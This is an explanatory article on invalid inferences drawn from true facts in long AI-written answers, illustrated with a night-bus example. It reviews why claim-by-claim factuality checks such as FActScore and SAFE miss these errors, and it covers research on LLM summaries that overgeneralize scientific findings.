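# Invalid inferences between individually correct facts in long-form answers

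## What is an invalid inference between correct facts?

An invalid inference between correct facts is a conclusion that does not follow from the true statements it is based on. For example, someone might compute a wrong total from two accurate figures, or conclude that one event caused a later one when the two are unrelated. Philosophers have catalogued mistakes of this sort since Aristotle.

People now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write long reports from many sources, and the old problem arises there too. The usual checks on these reports concentrate on individual facts, citations and readability. Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReportLogic* that these checks are incomplete, because a report can cite accurate statistics and read well but still support its central claims so poorly that a reader cannot verify how it reached its conclusion.

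### Terms and an example

An *atomic claim* is a short statement carrying one piece of information that a reader can check on its own. FActScore, a 2023 method for measuring the factual precision of long texts, uses units of this size. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* defines *premises* as the statements that serve as grounds for affirming another statement, the *conclusion*. A *warrant* is the rule or assumption that would justify moving from the premises to the conclusion. An *inference error* is a conclusion that does not follow from its premises, even though they are true.

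Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the night buses in a certain town have been a success. The town consists of two districts, north and south. The answer contains nine atomic claims, all true:

1. The night buses began in March 2023.
2. The town had 200 road injuries in 2022.
3. It had 150 road injuries in 2024.
4. The north has 10,000 residents.
5. Of the north's residents, 30% ride the night buses.
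6. The south has 40,000 residents.
7. Of the south's residents, 10% ride the night buses.
8. A certain company runs the night buses.
9. That company won a safety award in 2024.

(The count depends a little on how one cuts. "The night buses' operator won a 2024 safety award" could pass as a single claim, which would make eight, but it carries two pieces of information and a reader could check each of them alone.)

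The answer then gives three conclusions that don't follow from its facts: the night buses cut road injuries by a quarter, 20% of residents ride them, and the buses won a safety award.

The conclusion about injuries is a *causal* error. Injuries did fall by a quarter, from 200 to 150, but the town also lowered a speed limit between the two counts, and none of the nine claims shows how much of the fall, if any, the buses caused.

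The ridership figure of 20% is a *numerical* error. It is the midpoint between 30% and 10%, which is wrong because the districts are different sizes. There are 3,000 riders in the north and 4,000 in the south, which makes 7,000 out of 50,000 people, or 14%.

In a *chaining* error, an answer links two true statements through a term they share to reach a third statement that neither supports. For example, an answer might combine the facts that the company runs the night buses and that it won the award to conclude that it won the award for its night buses, when it actually won for its trams.

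### Conclusions that must follow and conclusions that probably do

In the strict sense logicians use, a deductive argument is valid if its conclusion cannot be false when its premises are true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) explains. Given the two populations and the two rates, the correct ridership figure must be 14%, and no further fact about the town could change it while those four claims stay true. Logicians call this property monotonicity, which means that adding a premise to a valid deductive argument never makes it invalid.

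Other arguments only make their conclusions more likely. An *inductive* argument goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, as when someone expects the sun to rise tomorrow because it always has. An *abductive* argument goes from facts to their best explanation, as when a prosecutor sums up the evidence and names the defendant. New information can undermine either kind of argument even when every premise is still true. The causal conclusion about the buses is abductive, and the news about the speed limit weakens it, although the start date and both injury counts are still correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people tend to go too far in looking for causes and find them where there are none.

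Most conclusions in ordinary prose seem to belong to this looser family, though philosophers disagree about this. Some hold that deductive reasoning is widespread outside specialist fields, or that deductive validity should remain the main test of a correct argument. Hitchcock (2009), in *The Culture of Spoken Arguments*, maintains that people rarely argue in formally valid patterns, and he offers a test better suited to how they do argue. An argument passes if its step from reasons to conclusion is covered by a general rule that deserves acceptance. "It is raining, so there are clouds overhead" passes because there are clouds overhead when it rains, even though formal logic does not connect rain with clouds.

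The rule can have exceptions. Hitchcock separates inferences that are valid for the most part from inferences that are valid other things being equal. An example of the first kind is "All observed swans are white, so all swans are white." This was reasonable for Europeans until they met the black swans of Australia, because a colour shared by all observed birds of a genus usually belongs to the whole genus. An example of the second kind is "Brutus killed Caesar, so Brutus did something morally wrong." Killing is wrong unless special circumstances excuse it, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to point to such a circumstance. Hitchcock tried the test on 37 inferences, nearly all by callers to phone-in programmes broadcast in and around Hamilton, Canada. He could apply it to every one, though he concedes that another analyst might have classified them differently.

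An inference to an uncertain conclusion is invalid if it fails to meet a suitable standard of support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* describes a widely used standard with three requirements. The premises must be acceptable, which usually means true; relevant, meaning they lend the conclusion at least some support; and sufficient, meaning they give enough support for the conclusion to count as true, likely or plausible, whichever the arguer claims. The injury figures are true, and they are relevant because a fall after March 2023 is some evidence that the buses helped. They are insufficient for "the buses cut injuries by a quarter", but they might well be sufficient for "injuries fell by a quarter after the buses began, and the buses may have contributed".

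So in prose, an invalid conclusion is usually stated more strongly than the premises allow, and weaker wording can often repair it. This doesn't work for every inference error. If the premises imply that exactly 14% of residents ride, then "20% of residents ride" is still wrong with "probably" in front of it.

How much support a conclusion needs is a matter of judgment and varies with the question. A study by Zhao and colleagues gives some idea of how much people differ. They asked trained annotators to compare pairs of machine-written reports for logical quality, which included organisation and flow as well as inference. Agreement on the overall verdict, measured by Fleiss' kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.37 without written criteria and 0.71 with criteria written for the particular pair of reports. People can apparently judge logical quality fairly consistently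 when they have specific criteria.

### Grounds, claim and warrant

The word "warrant" comes from the British philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who proposed a new way of laying out arguments in *The Uses of Argument* (1958). In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) reconstructs the idea as a series of challenges. Someone makes an assertion, which Toulmin calls the *claim*. A challenger asks what the speaker has to go on, and the speaker replies with the *grounds*. A challenger who accepts the grounds can still ask how the speaker gets from them to the claim, and the answer is the *warrant*.

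In Toulmin's own example, the claim is that Harry is a British subject, and the grounds are that he was born in Bermuda. The warrant is that a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The word "generally" is a *qualifier*, which marks the strength of the warrant. The warrant fails if neither of Harry's parents is of British nationality, or if he has changed his nationality. Toulmin calls these exceptions conditions of *rebuttal*. Someone who doubts the warrant itself can ask for its *backing*, which here is the British Nationality Acts.

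The three conclusions about the night buses fit the same layout:

| Claim | Grounds | Warrant it would need | Exception that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buses cut injuries by a quarter | Buses began in March 2023; 200 injuries in 2022, 150 in 2024 | If injuries fall after a change, the change caused the fall | Something else changed too: a speed limit |
| 20% of residents ride | 30% ride in the north, 10% in the south | A town's rate is the average of its districts' rates | The districts differ in size |
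| The night buses won an award | The company runs the night buses; the company won an award | An award to a company is an award to each of its services | The award was for one service, the trams |

None of these warrants is absurd. The second would give exactly the right figure if the two districts were the same size, and few people would object to the third if the company ran only night buses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an account on which most fallacies have a reasonable counterpart with the same form, which makes it hard to tell the two apart in a given case. The wording of the bus answer isn't enough to tell them apart, so a reader has to know about the speed limit or the trams, or notice that one district is four times the size of the other.

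Philosophers disagree about whether a warrant is an unstated premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on informal logic treats it roughly that way, listing "implicit premises" that supply the warrant for an inference. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock rejects this view, arguing that a warrant is a general rule *in accordance with which* a conclusion follows *from* its premises.

The definition of an inference error depends on keeping the warrant separate from the premises. If we add "nothing else that affects road injuries changed" to the grounds of the bus argument as a hidden premise, the argument becomes much stronger, but its fault is now that one premise is false. Anyone who repaired every bad argument this way would find hardly any inference errors, only false statements that nobody had written. Keeping the warrant separate lets us say, as people ordinarily would, that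 the facts in the answer are true but the step from them is bad.

Hitchcock's version also has the practical advantage that a reader can apply it to machine-written text without a theory of what went on inside the machine. Usually many rules could license the same step, some broader than others, and he thinks it is a mistake to ask which of them the argument "actually" assumes. When nobody can question the author, the question is how one *might* get from the grounds to the claim, and whether any rule that would license that step is an established one.

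Critics have objected that grounds and warrants are impossible to tell apart in practice. Hitchcock tested this on 50 arguments taken at random from English-language books in a research university's library, and reports that he had no difficulty separating the two in 49. He did the sorting himself, so the result shows that a philosopher committed to the distinction can apply it, but not that two readers working separately would write down the same warrant.

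### False facts, contradictions and omissions

An inference error is a bad step from true facts, and it is easy to confuse with other faults. The simplest of these is a false fact. If the answer put the 2022 injury count at 240, it would contain a false atomic claim, but the reasoning built on that claim could still be valid. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) labels steps that introduce facts separately from steps that draw inferences. In one example, an answer puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and that of California at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the paper counts the inference as correct because it follows from the two figures.

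A conclusion that rests on an inference error can be false, as "20% of residents ride" is, or true by luck. If a careful study later found that the buses had cut injuries by a quarter, the answer's conclusion would be correct, but the inference behind it would still be invalid.

A contradiction is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, such as the answer giving the town 50,000 residents in one paragraph and 60,000 in another. At least one of them must be false, whereas the premises of an inference error can all be true together. Zhao and colleagues score these faults separately, with internal consistency as one of their eight dimensions and warrants and causal reasoning as another. They do not score external factual accuracy.

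Omission is the hardest fault to separate from invalid inference, because the causal error depends on an omission. An answer that listed the injury counts, said nothing about their cause and left out the speed limit would be incomplete. If it also said that the buses cut injuries, it would contain an inference error, because the missing speed limit undermines that conclusion. A sentence such as "The night buses began in March 2023, and road injuries have since fallen from 200 to 150" falls between the two, because it makes no causal claim but most readers will infer one.

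### Wikipedia's rule against synthesis

Wikipedia's no original research policy addresses this problem by forbidding editors to combine material from several sources, or from different parts of one source, to reach or imply a conclusion that no source explicitly states. If one reliable source supports A and another supports B, an editor may write "A and B, therefore C" only if a reliable source has already published the same argument about the same topic.

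The policy illustrates this with a sentence about the United Nations. The first half gives the organisation's stated aim of keeping the peace, and the second half continues "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". Both halves may have good sources, but together they imply that the UN has failed. The policy's second version has "and" instead of "but" and "only 160 wars" instead of "160 wars", and the same two facts now imply that the UN has done rather well. The inference depends entirely on a conjunction and an adverb, so a search for words like "because" or "hence" would miss it.

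The rule is stricter than a test of validity because it requires a source to have published the conclusion, however well an editor has reasoned. Routine calculations, such as adding numbers or converting units, are an exception if editors agree that the result is correct and reflects the sources fairly. The policy separately warns against comparing statistics from sources that used different methods. An editor could probably calculate the 14% ridership figure and print it, but could not write that the night buses may have helped to reduce injuries, though that is reasonable, without finding a source that had already made the connection.

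## Why does checking an answer claim by claim miss these errors?

A *claim-by-claim check* splits an answer into atomic claims, compares each one with a source and reports the share that the source supports. Researchers turned to such checks because long answers mix true and false information, often within a single sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false label for such a sentence would be wrong about part of it.

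Splitting solves that problem. But an inference is a relation between statements, and a list of separate statements may no longer contain it.

### How the check works

FActScore tests biographies against English Wikipedia. In the automatic version, a program cuts the biography into sentences and gives them one at a time to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which lists the atomic claims in each. For every claim, a search program fetches five short passages from the person's Wikipedia page. A second model reads the passages and the claim and answers "True" or "False". The share of claims marked true is the biography's score.

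Some claims make no sense outside their sentence, so many systems rewrite them before checking. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a program that splits sentences and repairs the pieces. In one example, the program replaces "He" with "Albert Einstein" in the claim "He received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921", so that a checker can tell whom the claim is about. The replacement does not restore any reason the original text gave for the claim.

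In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which applies much the same method to questions on many topics. It splits an answer into claims, looks each one up with Google Search and has a model rate it. According to *HalluLens* (2025), the model was a version of GPT-3.5, and the final score combines precision with *recall*, which depends on how many facts people like an answer to contain. An accurate answer can therefore lose points for being short. In one comparison, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but its combined score at a target of 64 facts was only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo.

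Recall adds information about quantity, but not about how the facts fit together. The combined measure is calculated from only the target and each answer's counts of supported and unsupported claims. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google Search with a Wikipedia search program to save money, and tested the substitute by comparing these two counts with SAFE's. The correlations were 0.93 and 0.82.

### Factual precision and what it assumes

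If S is the number of claims in an answer that the source supports and N is the number that it does not, then

factual precision = S ÷ (S + N)

A model's FActScore is the average of this figure over all the prompts it does not decline. Min and colleagues explicitly assume that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later version built on open models, lists the same three assumptions.

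A fourth assumption is that if every claim is true, the text that combines them is also true. Chiang and Lee (2024) spell this out in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. The formula depends on this assumption because S and N don't change with the order of the claims or the words that join them.

Min and colleagues did allow for one relation between claims when people did the checking. Annotators could mark a true claim irrelevant if it only expanded on an unsupported one. For example, a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia said that she had appeared in a certain television show, but Wikipedia did not support this. The annotators therefore marked the next claim, that this was a television show, irrelevant even though it was true. They had no label for an invalid conclusion drawn from true claims.

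This is only a minor criticism of FActScore, given what it was built to measure. It found many factual errors. Human checkers gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3%, and the best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores. Min and colleagues chose biographies because their content is mostly specific and beyond dispute, and they warn that the method may not suit nuanced human writing that deceives by implication. The mistake is to take a high score to mean that an answer's conclusions are sound.

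### Scoring the night-bus answer

The night-bus answer contains nine true claims and three conclusions that don't follow from them. Its score depends on what happens to the conclusions.

| Splitter | Checker | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the three conclusions | Accepts the nine facts | 9 of 9, or 100% |
| Keeps the three conclusions | Accepts the nine facts, rejects all three conclusions | 9 of 12, or 75% |
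| Keeps the three conclusions | Rejects two, accepts the safety award | 10 of 12, or 83% |
| Keeps the three conclusions | Accepts everything | 12 of 12, or 100% |

A claim-by-claim check misses an inference error when the conclusion never reaches the checker or when the checker accepts it.

Even the 75% in the second row doesn't show that the reasoning is at fault, because an answer with nine true facts and three invented ones would get the same score. Every claim also counts equally, so padding raises the score. If the answer also listed thirty true facts about routes and timetables, it would score 39 out of 42, or 93%, even though the question was whether the buses had been a success and everything it concluded about that was wrong.

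### Whether the conclusion survives splitting

Whether a splitter preserves a causal claim depends largely on wording. It will probably keep "The night buses cut road injuries by a quarter" whole, because the sentence is simple and has no obvious place to split. "Road injuries fell by a quarter because the night buses began" tells the reader the same thing, but expresses the causal claim through a conjunction. In their prompt, Tran and colleagues explicitly instruct their splitter to turn "A because B" into A and B. This produces "Road injuries fell by a quarter" and "The night buses began", which are both true, but leaves the false causal claim off the list of claims to check.

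Their prompt has the same rule for "so" and "but". The rule for "but" would also remove the implication from the sentence about the United Nations in Wikipedia's policy on synthesis, because that implication depends entirely on the word "but".

Chiang and Lee give a more absurd example, in which a sentence says that Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. Both facts are true, but the inference is nonsense. If a splitter removes the "because", the sentence gets a perfect score. Chiang and Lee mention this kind of error but do not evaluate it, and they write that earlier work had not done so either.

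Some inferences arise only when two sentences are read together. If the answer gives the start date of the night buses in one sentence and the injury counts in the next, FActScore's splitter receives the sentences separately, so it cannot list a connection that only the pair suggests. One possible fix is to have the splitter list the relations in a passage before splitting it.

Splitters also often seem to divide answers too finely. When people revised InstructGPT's lists of claims for Min and colleagues, they merged claims in 34% of cases and split them further in 18%.

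### Whether the checker can judge it

Suppose the splitter keeps "20% of residents ride the night buses" and the checker marks it as unsupported because it finds no source for it. The result is right, but the checker may have reached it for the wrong reason. The correct figure, 14%, would probably have failed the same search, since nobody had published it either. An answer with nine true facts and this percentage would then score 9 out of 10 whether the percentage was right or wrong.

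This kind of checker separates published conclusions from unpublished ones. It works like Wikipedia's rule against synthesis, but without the exception for routine calculations. It will raise a *false alarm*, marking a correct statement as wrong, whenever an answer correctly draws a conclusion that its sources don't state. A capable model could do the calculation itself, but only if the retrieved passages happened to include both populations and both rates.

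A more lenient checker makes the opposite mistake and accepts claims that the source doesn't support. Most of ChatGPT's errors were of this kind when Min and colleagues had it judge claims against Wikipedia. In another of their tests, a smaller model accepted the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, even though it was given passages from his Wikipedia page, which calls him a Canadian architect. They attributed the error to an association between the name and the nationality. A checker could also accept an invalid conclusion because it sounds plausible. For example, if a passage reports that the night buses' operator won a safety award, the checker might accept "the night buses won a safety award".

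People find such cases hard too. When two annotators checked a tenth of the biographies in the FActScore study, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the model. Of the disagreements, 16% were over information that Wikipedia made very likely but did not state. For example, one biography said that the cricketer Jack Leach had "since become" a member of the England Test team. Wikipedia confirmed that he was a member but was less clear about when he became one. The study used biographies because they leave little room for argument. An answer about whether a bus service has succeeded would presumably produce more disagreement of this kind.

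### Two people in one biography

Chiang and Lee's experiments concern mistaken identity, which resembles the chaining error in the night-bus answer. They asked Llama-2-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia covers at least two men of that name, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970. The model gave the swimmer's date of birth and the other man's date of death as though they belonged to one person. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so the paragraph gets a FActScore of 100%, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the swimmer died in 1970.

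Their alternative, D-FActScore, adds two steps. First it groups claims that a reader with no outside knowledge might take to be about the same person. Then it finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the group's claims against that page only. The score is still the share of supported claims. In the Hanley case, the dates of birth and death end up in one group, and neither man's page supports both. If those two dates were the whole biography, it would score 2 out of 2 under FActScore and 1 out of 2 under D-FActScore.

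For the experiments, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, 4.6 people per name on average. The models wrote each biography from five retrieved passages, which could describe different people. Three annotators then scored 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent people per text | Actual people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
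| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The last two columns explain most of the difference. ChatGPT usually wrote about two people and made it clear that there were two. Llama's paragraphs read as if they described one person, but they combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama also scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee attribute this to Llama's tendency to copy sentences from the passages, which keeps each claim accurate but doesn't show which claims are about which person.

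These models date from 2023, and the names were chosen to cause confusion, so the figures don't measure how often models merge different people in ordinary use. But the error arises even when nobody is trying to deceive. The error is also harder to detect automatically than by hand. When GPT-3.5 did the grouping and ChatGPT did the checking, Llama's D-FActScore was 86.4, eight points higher than the score from human evaluation of the same paragraphs.

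Grouping by person fixes only this kind of bad combination. It would not catch the error involving the safety award in the night-bus answer, because there is only one bus company, and a page about it would support both the claim that it runs the night buses and the claim that it won the award.

### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built MontageLie, a larger test of the same weakness. In their opening example, Mike hit Amy, the two broke up, and then Amy went to the cinema with John. A text that puts the cinema trip first suggests that Amy's evening with John provoked the violence, even though every event in it is still true.

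They made their test from existing summaries of novels and television episodes. For each summary, the model GPT-4o mini listed the events in chronological order, and a program shuffled the list. The amount of shuffling is the share of all possible pairs of events that are now in the wrong order. With five events there are ten pairs, so if one pair is reversed, the amount is 10%. There are four levels of difficulty:

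| Level | Share of pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| Easy | 80–90% |
| Medium | 55–65% |
| Hard | 30–40% |
| Extreme | 5–15% |

The least shuffled texts are the hardest to catch because they differ least from the truth. An extreme lie about five events, for example, swaps only two adjacent events.

GPT-4o mini then wrote the false summary one event at a time. When given the whole shuffled list at once, it often failed to keep to the order. At each step it was told that the new event happened after everything so far and that it should continue the story naturally, without needless linking phrases. It also rewrote every summary, correct or false, in another narrative style, for example with flashbacks, to test whether a change of style alone would affect the scores.

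The finished set has 1,303 instances, 637 from books and 666 from television. Each consists of a source text, a correct summary, four false ones, and a rewritten version of each summary. The sources average about 4,200 words and the summaries about 260.

Two annotators, one of them an author of the paper, checked 50 instances containing 200 lies and 200 rewritten texts. They judged whether each lie changed the meaning, kept the original events and read smoothly. At every level, at least 94% of the lies met each criterion. At least 98% of the rewritten texts kept their meaning, and at least 98% had a different narrative structure. The annotators had compared their judgements on only five instances beforehand, and they agreed on 75% to 100% of those judgements, depending on the question.

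### What the scores mean

Zheng and colleagues report results as *AUC-ROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen lie, with a tie counting as half. For example, if two correct texts score 90 and 70 and two lies score 80 and 60, the correct text scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 75%. An evaluator that guesses gets about 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

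FActScore, run with GPT-4o mini, averaged 50.45% over the four levels, no better than guessing. The same model averaged 64.23% when it gave the whole summary a single score for consistency with the source. Methods that check a summary sentence by sentence fell in between, the best at 56.63%.

We would expect FActScore to get a result near 50%, because a correct summary and its shuffled versions contain the same events. They therefore produce nearly the same list of claims, and both get high scores. A better judge would hardly help, because the claims it receives have lost most of the information about order. The whole-text score isn't good, but a more capable model can raise it. In the Qwen3 family of open models, it rose from 50.90% for the smallest model tested (1.7 billion parameters) to 63.49% for the largest (32 billion).

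The models in the study are small or old by current standards. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, and the largest open model has 70 billion parameters. The 64% figure is for those judges, and today's best models may do much better.

A machine wrote all the incorrect summaries, while the correct ones came from existing collections, so an evaluator might gain a few points from style alone. ROUGE, which only measures word overlap, reached about 54%. The sources are also all English stories, where the order of events matters a great deal. It may matter much less in a report on bus policy.

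MontageLie tests whether a check detects relations between claims, which is not quite the same as testing for inference errors. Each lie presents its events in an order that never happened. That order is a false statement about the world, even if no single claim contains it. The benchmark doesn't show whether a check would detect a bad conclusion drawn from events in the right order.

### DoveScore

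The same paper proposes a remedy, DoveScore, which keeps the splitting and adds a check on order. A model first sorts the claims into descriptions, such as "octopuses have three hearts", and events, such as a resignation. It checks all of them against the source. It then arranges the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives. The formula is

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

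E is the share of events that are correct and D is the share of descriptions that are correct. O measures how well the order of the two sequences agrees, and equals 1 minus the share of pairs that are reversed. The weight α is the share of claims that are events.

In the example of Mike and Amy, all three claims describe events and are true, so α and E are both 1. Putting the cinema trip first reverses two of the three pairs, so O is one third. The DoveScore is 33%, whereas FActScore would give 100%.

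Across the whole test, DoveScore did far better than FActScore but barely better than having the same model read the complete text:

| AUC-ROC (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 50.85 | 51.06 | 50.24 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| GPT-4o mini, whole text | 68.77 | 66.39 | 63.17 | 58.57 | 64.23 |
| DoveScore | 69.06 | 68.27 | 65.80 | 57.87 | 65.25 |

DoveScore outperforms the whole-text judge by only about one percentage point on average, and is slightly behind it at the extreme level. Zheng and colleagues say the sorting step most needs further work. DoveScore takes more steps, but it shows users whether the events, the descriptions or the order lowered the score, which a single number for the whole text does not.

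It would not catch the causal error in the night-bus answer. The answer can give the 2022 injury count, then the start of the buses, then the 2024 count. The events happened in that order, so O is 1, but the answer is still wrong about what caused the drop in injuries.

### When splitting exposes a bad link

Splitting a claim can also reveal an error. Tran and colleagues tested this on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims that a checker has to mark as supported or refuted. They had one model judge each claim whole and then judge its pieces separately.

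The paper's example is a pair of claims about a gene variant, APOE4, in lab-grown neurons. In both, the variant increases two processes in the cells. In the first claim, it thereby *delays* the degeneration of a certain type of neuron, and in the second it thereby *causes* it. The paper labels the first claim as supported and the second as refuted. When the model judged each claim whole, it marked both as supported, apparently because the evidence for the two shared parts outweighed the problem with the last one. When the second claim was split, the model judged its third part, "APOE4 expression causes GABA degeneration", separately and rejected it.

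The splitter kept the causal link here because the link was in a verb, "causing", which could become a sentence of its own. If the claim had said that the neurons degenerated "because" of the two processes, the rule in the splitter's prompt would have removed the link. The checker could also compare the claim with research, since biologists had studied the same question. Nobody had studied the link between the night buses and road injuries.

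How the verdicts were combined was just as important. Two of the three pieces were supported, so factual precision would be 67%, and a majority vote would still pass the whole claim. The claim fails only under a stricter rule, where one refuted piece refutes the whole claim. The paper describes both rules in different places, but only the stricter one gives the result in the example.

On SciFact as a whole, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 79.9% when claims were split. Isolated links probably don't account for all of that gain. Tran and colleagues count 64 supported and 124 refuted claims in the collection, so a checker that always answered "refuted" would be right about 66% of the time, more often than the model that judged the claims whole. A rule that lets one refuted piece decide the verdict makes "refuted" a more likely answer.

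The gains were also uneven. On FEVER, a collection of mostly simple claims, splitting raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers replaced their own splitting prompt with FActScore's, splitting lowered accuracy on some collections, from 89.8% to 80.9% on FEVER and from 69.1% to 49.4% on a set of claims about Covid-19. They blame prompts that split claims too finely and lose details such as who said something or how many years a comparison covers.

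## When do models turn true associations into false causes?

Two things are *associated* if they occur together more often than they would by chance, or if one tends to change when the other does. Causation is only one of several possible reasons for an association, so an answer can report the association correctly and still give the wrong reason for it. The claim that the night buses cut road injuries by a quarter is an example of this error.

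### The night buses and the speed limit

The simplest mistake is to assume that an earlier event caused a later one. The night buses came before the lower injury count, but so did the new speed limit. The order of events shows only that the 2024 figure did not cause the buses to start. Order can still suggest a cause, which is why the reshuffled stories in MontageLie can mislead a reader without using the word "because".

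A *common cause* is harder to spot. In the usual example, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and drownings. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from this example. Suppose the town council adopted a road safety plan in 2022 that brought in both the night buses and the lower speed limit. The buses and the fall in injuries would then coincide even if nobody rode a bus.

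More examples of the same kind would expose a coincidence but not a common cause. If the buses and the fall in injuries coincided by chance, then in ten other towns with night buses, injuries would probably rise in some and fall in others. If all ten towns had adopted the same plan, injuries would tend to fall in all of them, and the argument for the buses would look stronger even though it was no more valid.

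It would help to compare the town with a similar one that lowered its speed limit at the same time but ran no night buses. Suppose injuries there fell from 200 to 160. That is a fall of 40, compared with 50 in the first town, so the buses might account for the remaining 10, which is 5% of the original 200 rather than a quarter. Even this assumes that the two towns would otherwise have changed alike, and a gap of 10 between counts of this size could easily be due to chance.

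Knowing what time of day the injuries happened would help too. Night buses can hardly prevent many daytime injuries, so if most of the fall came in daylight, the buses can't have caused most of it. The best evidence would come from a county drawing lots to decide which of forty towns got night buses first. The towns' safety plans could not then influence the choice, so a clear difference in injuries afterwards would be good grounds for crediting the buses. In Toulmin's terms, the lottery gives the warrant for a causal claim backing that the sequence of events alone does not.

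### Reversed causes, selected cases and stretched findings

Sometimes the supposed effect is the cause. If the bus routes with the most frequent service also carry the most passengers, an answer might conclude that frequent service attracts passengers. That may well be true, but the company may also put more buses on routes that are already busy. A single year's figures would look the same in both cases.

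*Selection* can create an association where there was none. Du and colleagues use a hospital as an example. In a population of 10,000, 1,000 people have disease A and 1,000 have disease B. The diseases are unrelated, so 100 people have both. The hospital admits all 1,900 people who have either disease and nobody else. Of the 1,000 patients with A, 10% have B, the same as in the population. But all 900 patients without A have B, because they would not be in hospital otherwise. Anyone who looked only at the hospital's accurate records would think that A strongly protected against B.

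Finally, a writer can stretch a sound finding beyond the people or conditions in the study. For example, a trial might show that a drug works in adults over six months, and a summary might then recommend it to children for life. This error differs from the others because the original causal claim may be correct. *Causal overclaiming* turns an association into a cause, which a writer can do even while describing exactly the people in the study.

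### Summaries that go further than the research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models overgeneralize findings in 4,900 free-prose summaries. They tested ten models, the newest in March 2025. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

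Readers then looked for three kinds of broad conclusion in the originals and the summaries:

- A *generic* describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, as in "parental warmth is protective".
- A present-tense result suggests that what happened in a study holds now and in general.
- An action-guiding conclusion recommends something, such as a treatment.

One medical abstract reported that two doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, left out the doses and the 26-week period and summarized the drug as effective and safe for young people with the disease.

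The models differed widely in how often their summaries contained broad conclusions. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained one. With a plain request for a summary, the count was 89 for Llama 3.3 70B, 65 for ChatGPT-4o, 46 for DeepSeek, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19 for Claude 2. The difference from the abstracts was not statistically significant for any of the Claude models.

For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with human summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which experts write for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones, which did not differ significantly from the articles. University press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate, might have done worse.

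The oddest result came from asking for accuracy. One prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, and it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.11 to 3.26. Odds are the number of cases with a feature divided by the number without it, so doubling the odds doesn't double the share. If half of the summaries had a broad conclusion under the plain prompt, an odds ratio of 1.90 would raise that to about 66%. The effect varied by model:

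| Medical summaries with a broad conclusion, out of 100 | Plain prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that telling a model to avoid inaccuracy might backfire, like telling a person not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 was more useful, reducing the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

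These figures are weak evidence about false causes. The readers compared each summary with its source but did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording, as it sometimes may. Even a change of tense could make a conclusion count as broader. For example, one abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which counted as a broader conclusion, though many editors would accept the change.

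Some of the summaries contain causal overclaiming, but the study has no separate count of it. One abstract reported that, among women who had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The change from past to present tense is an overgeneralization. Changing "was associated with" to "lowers" also makes the claim causal, as "lowered" would have done.

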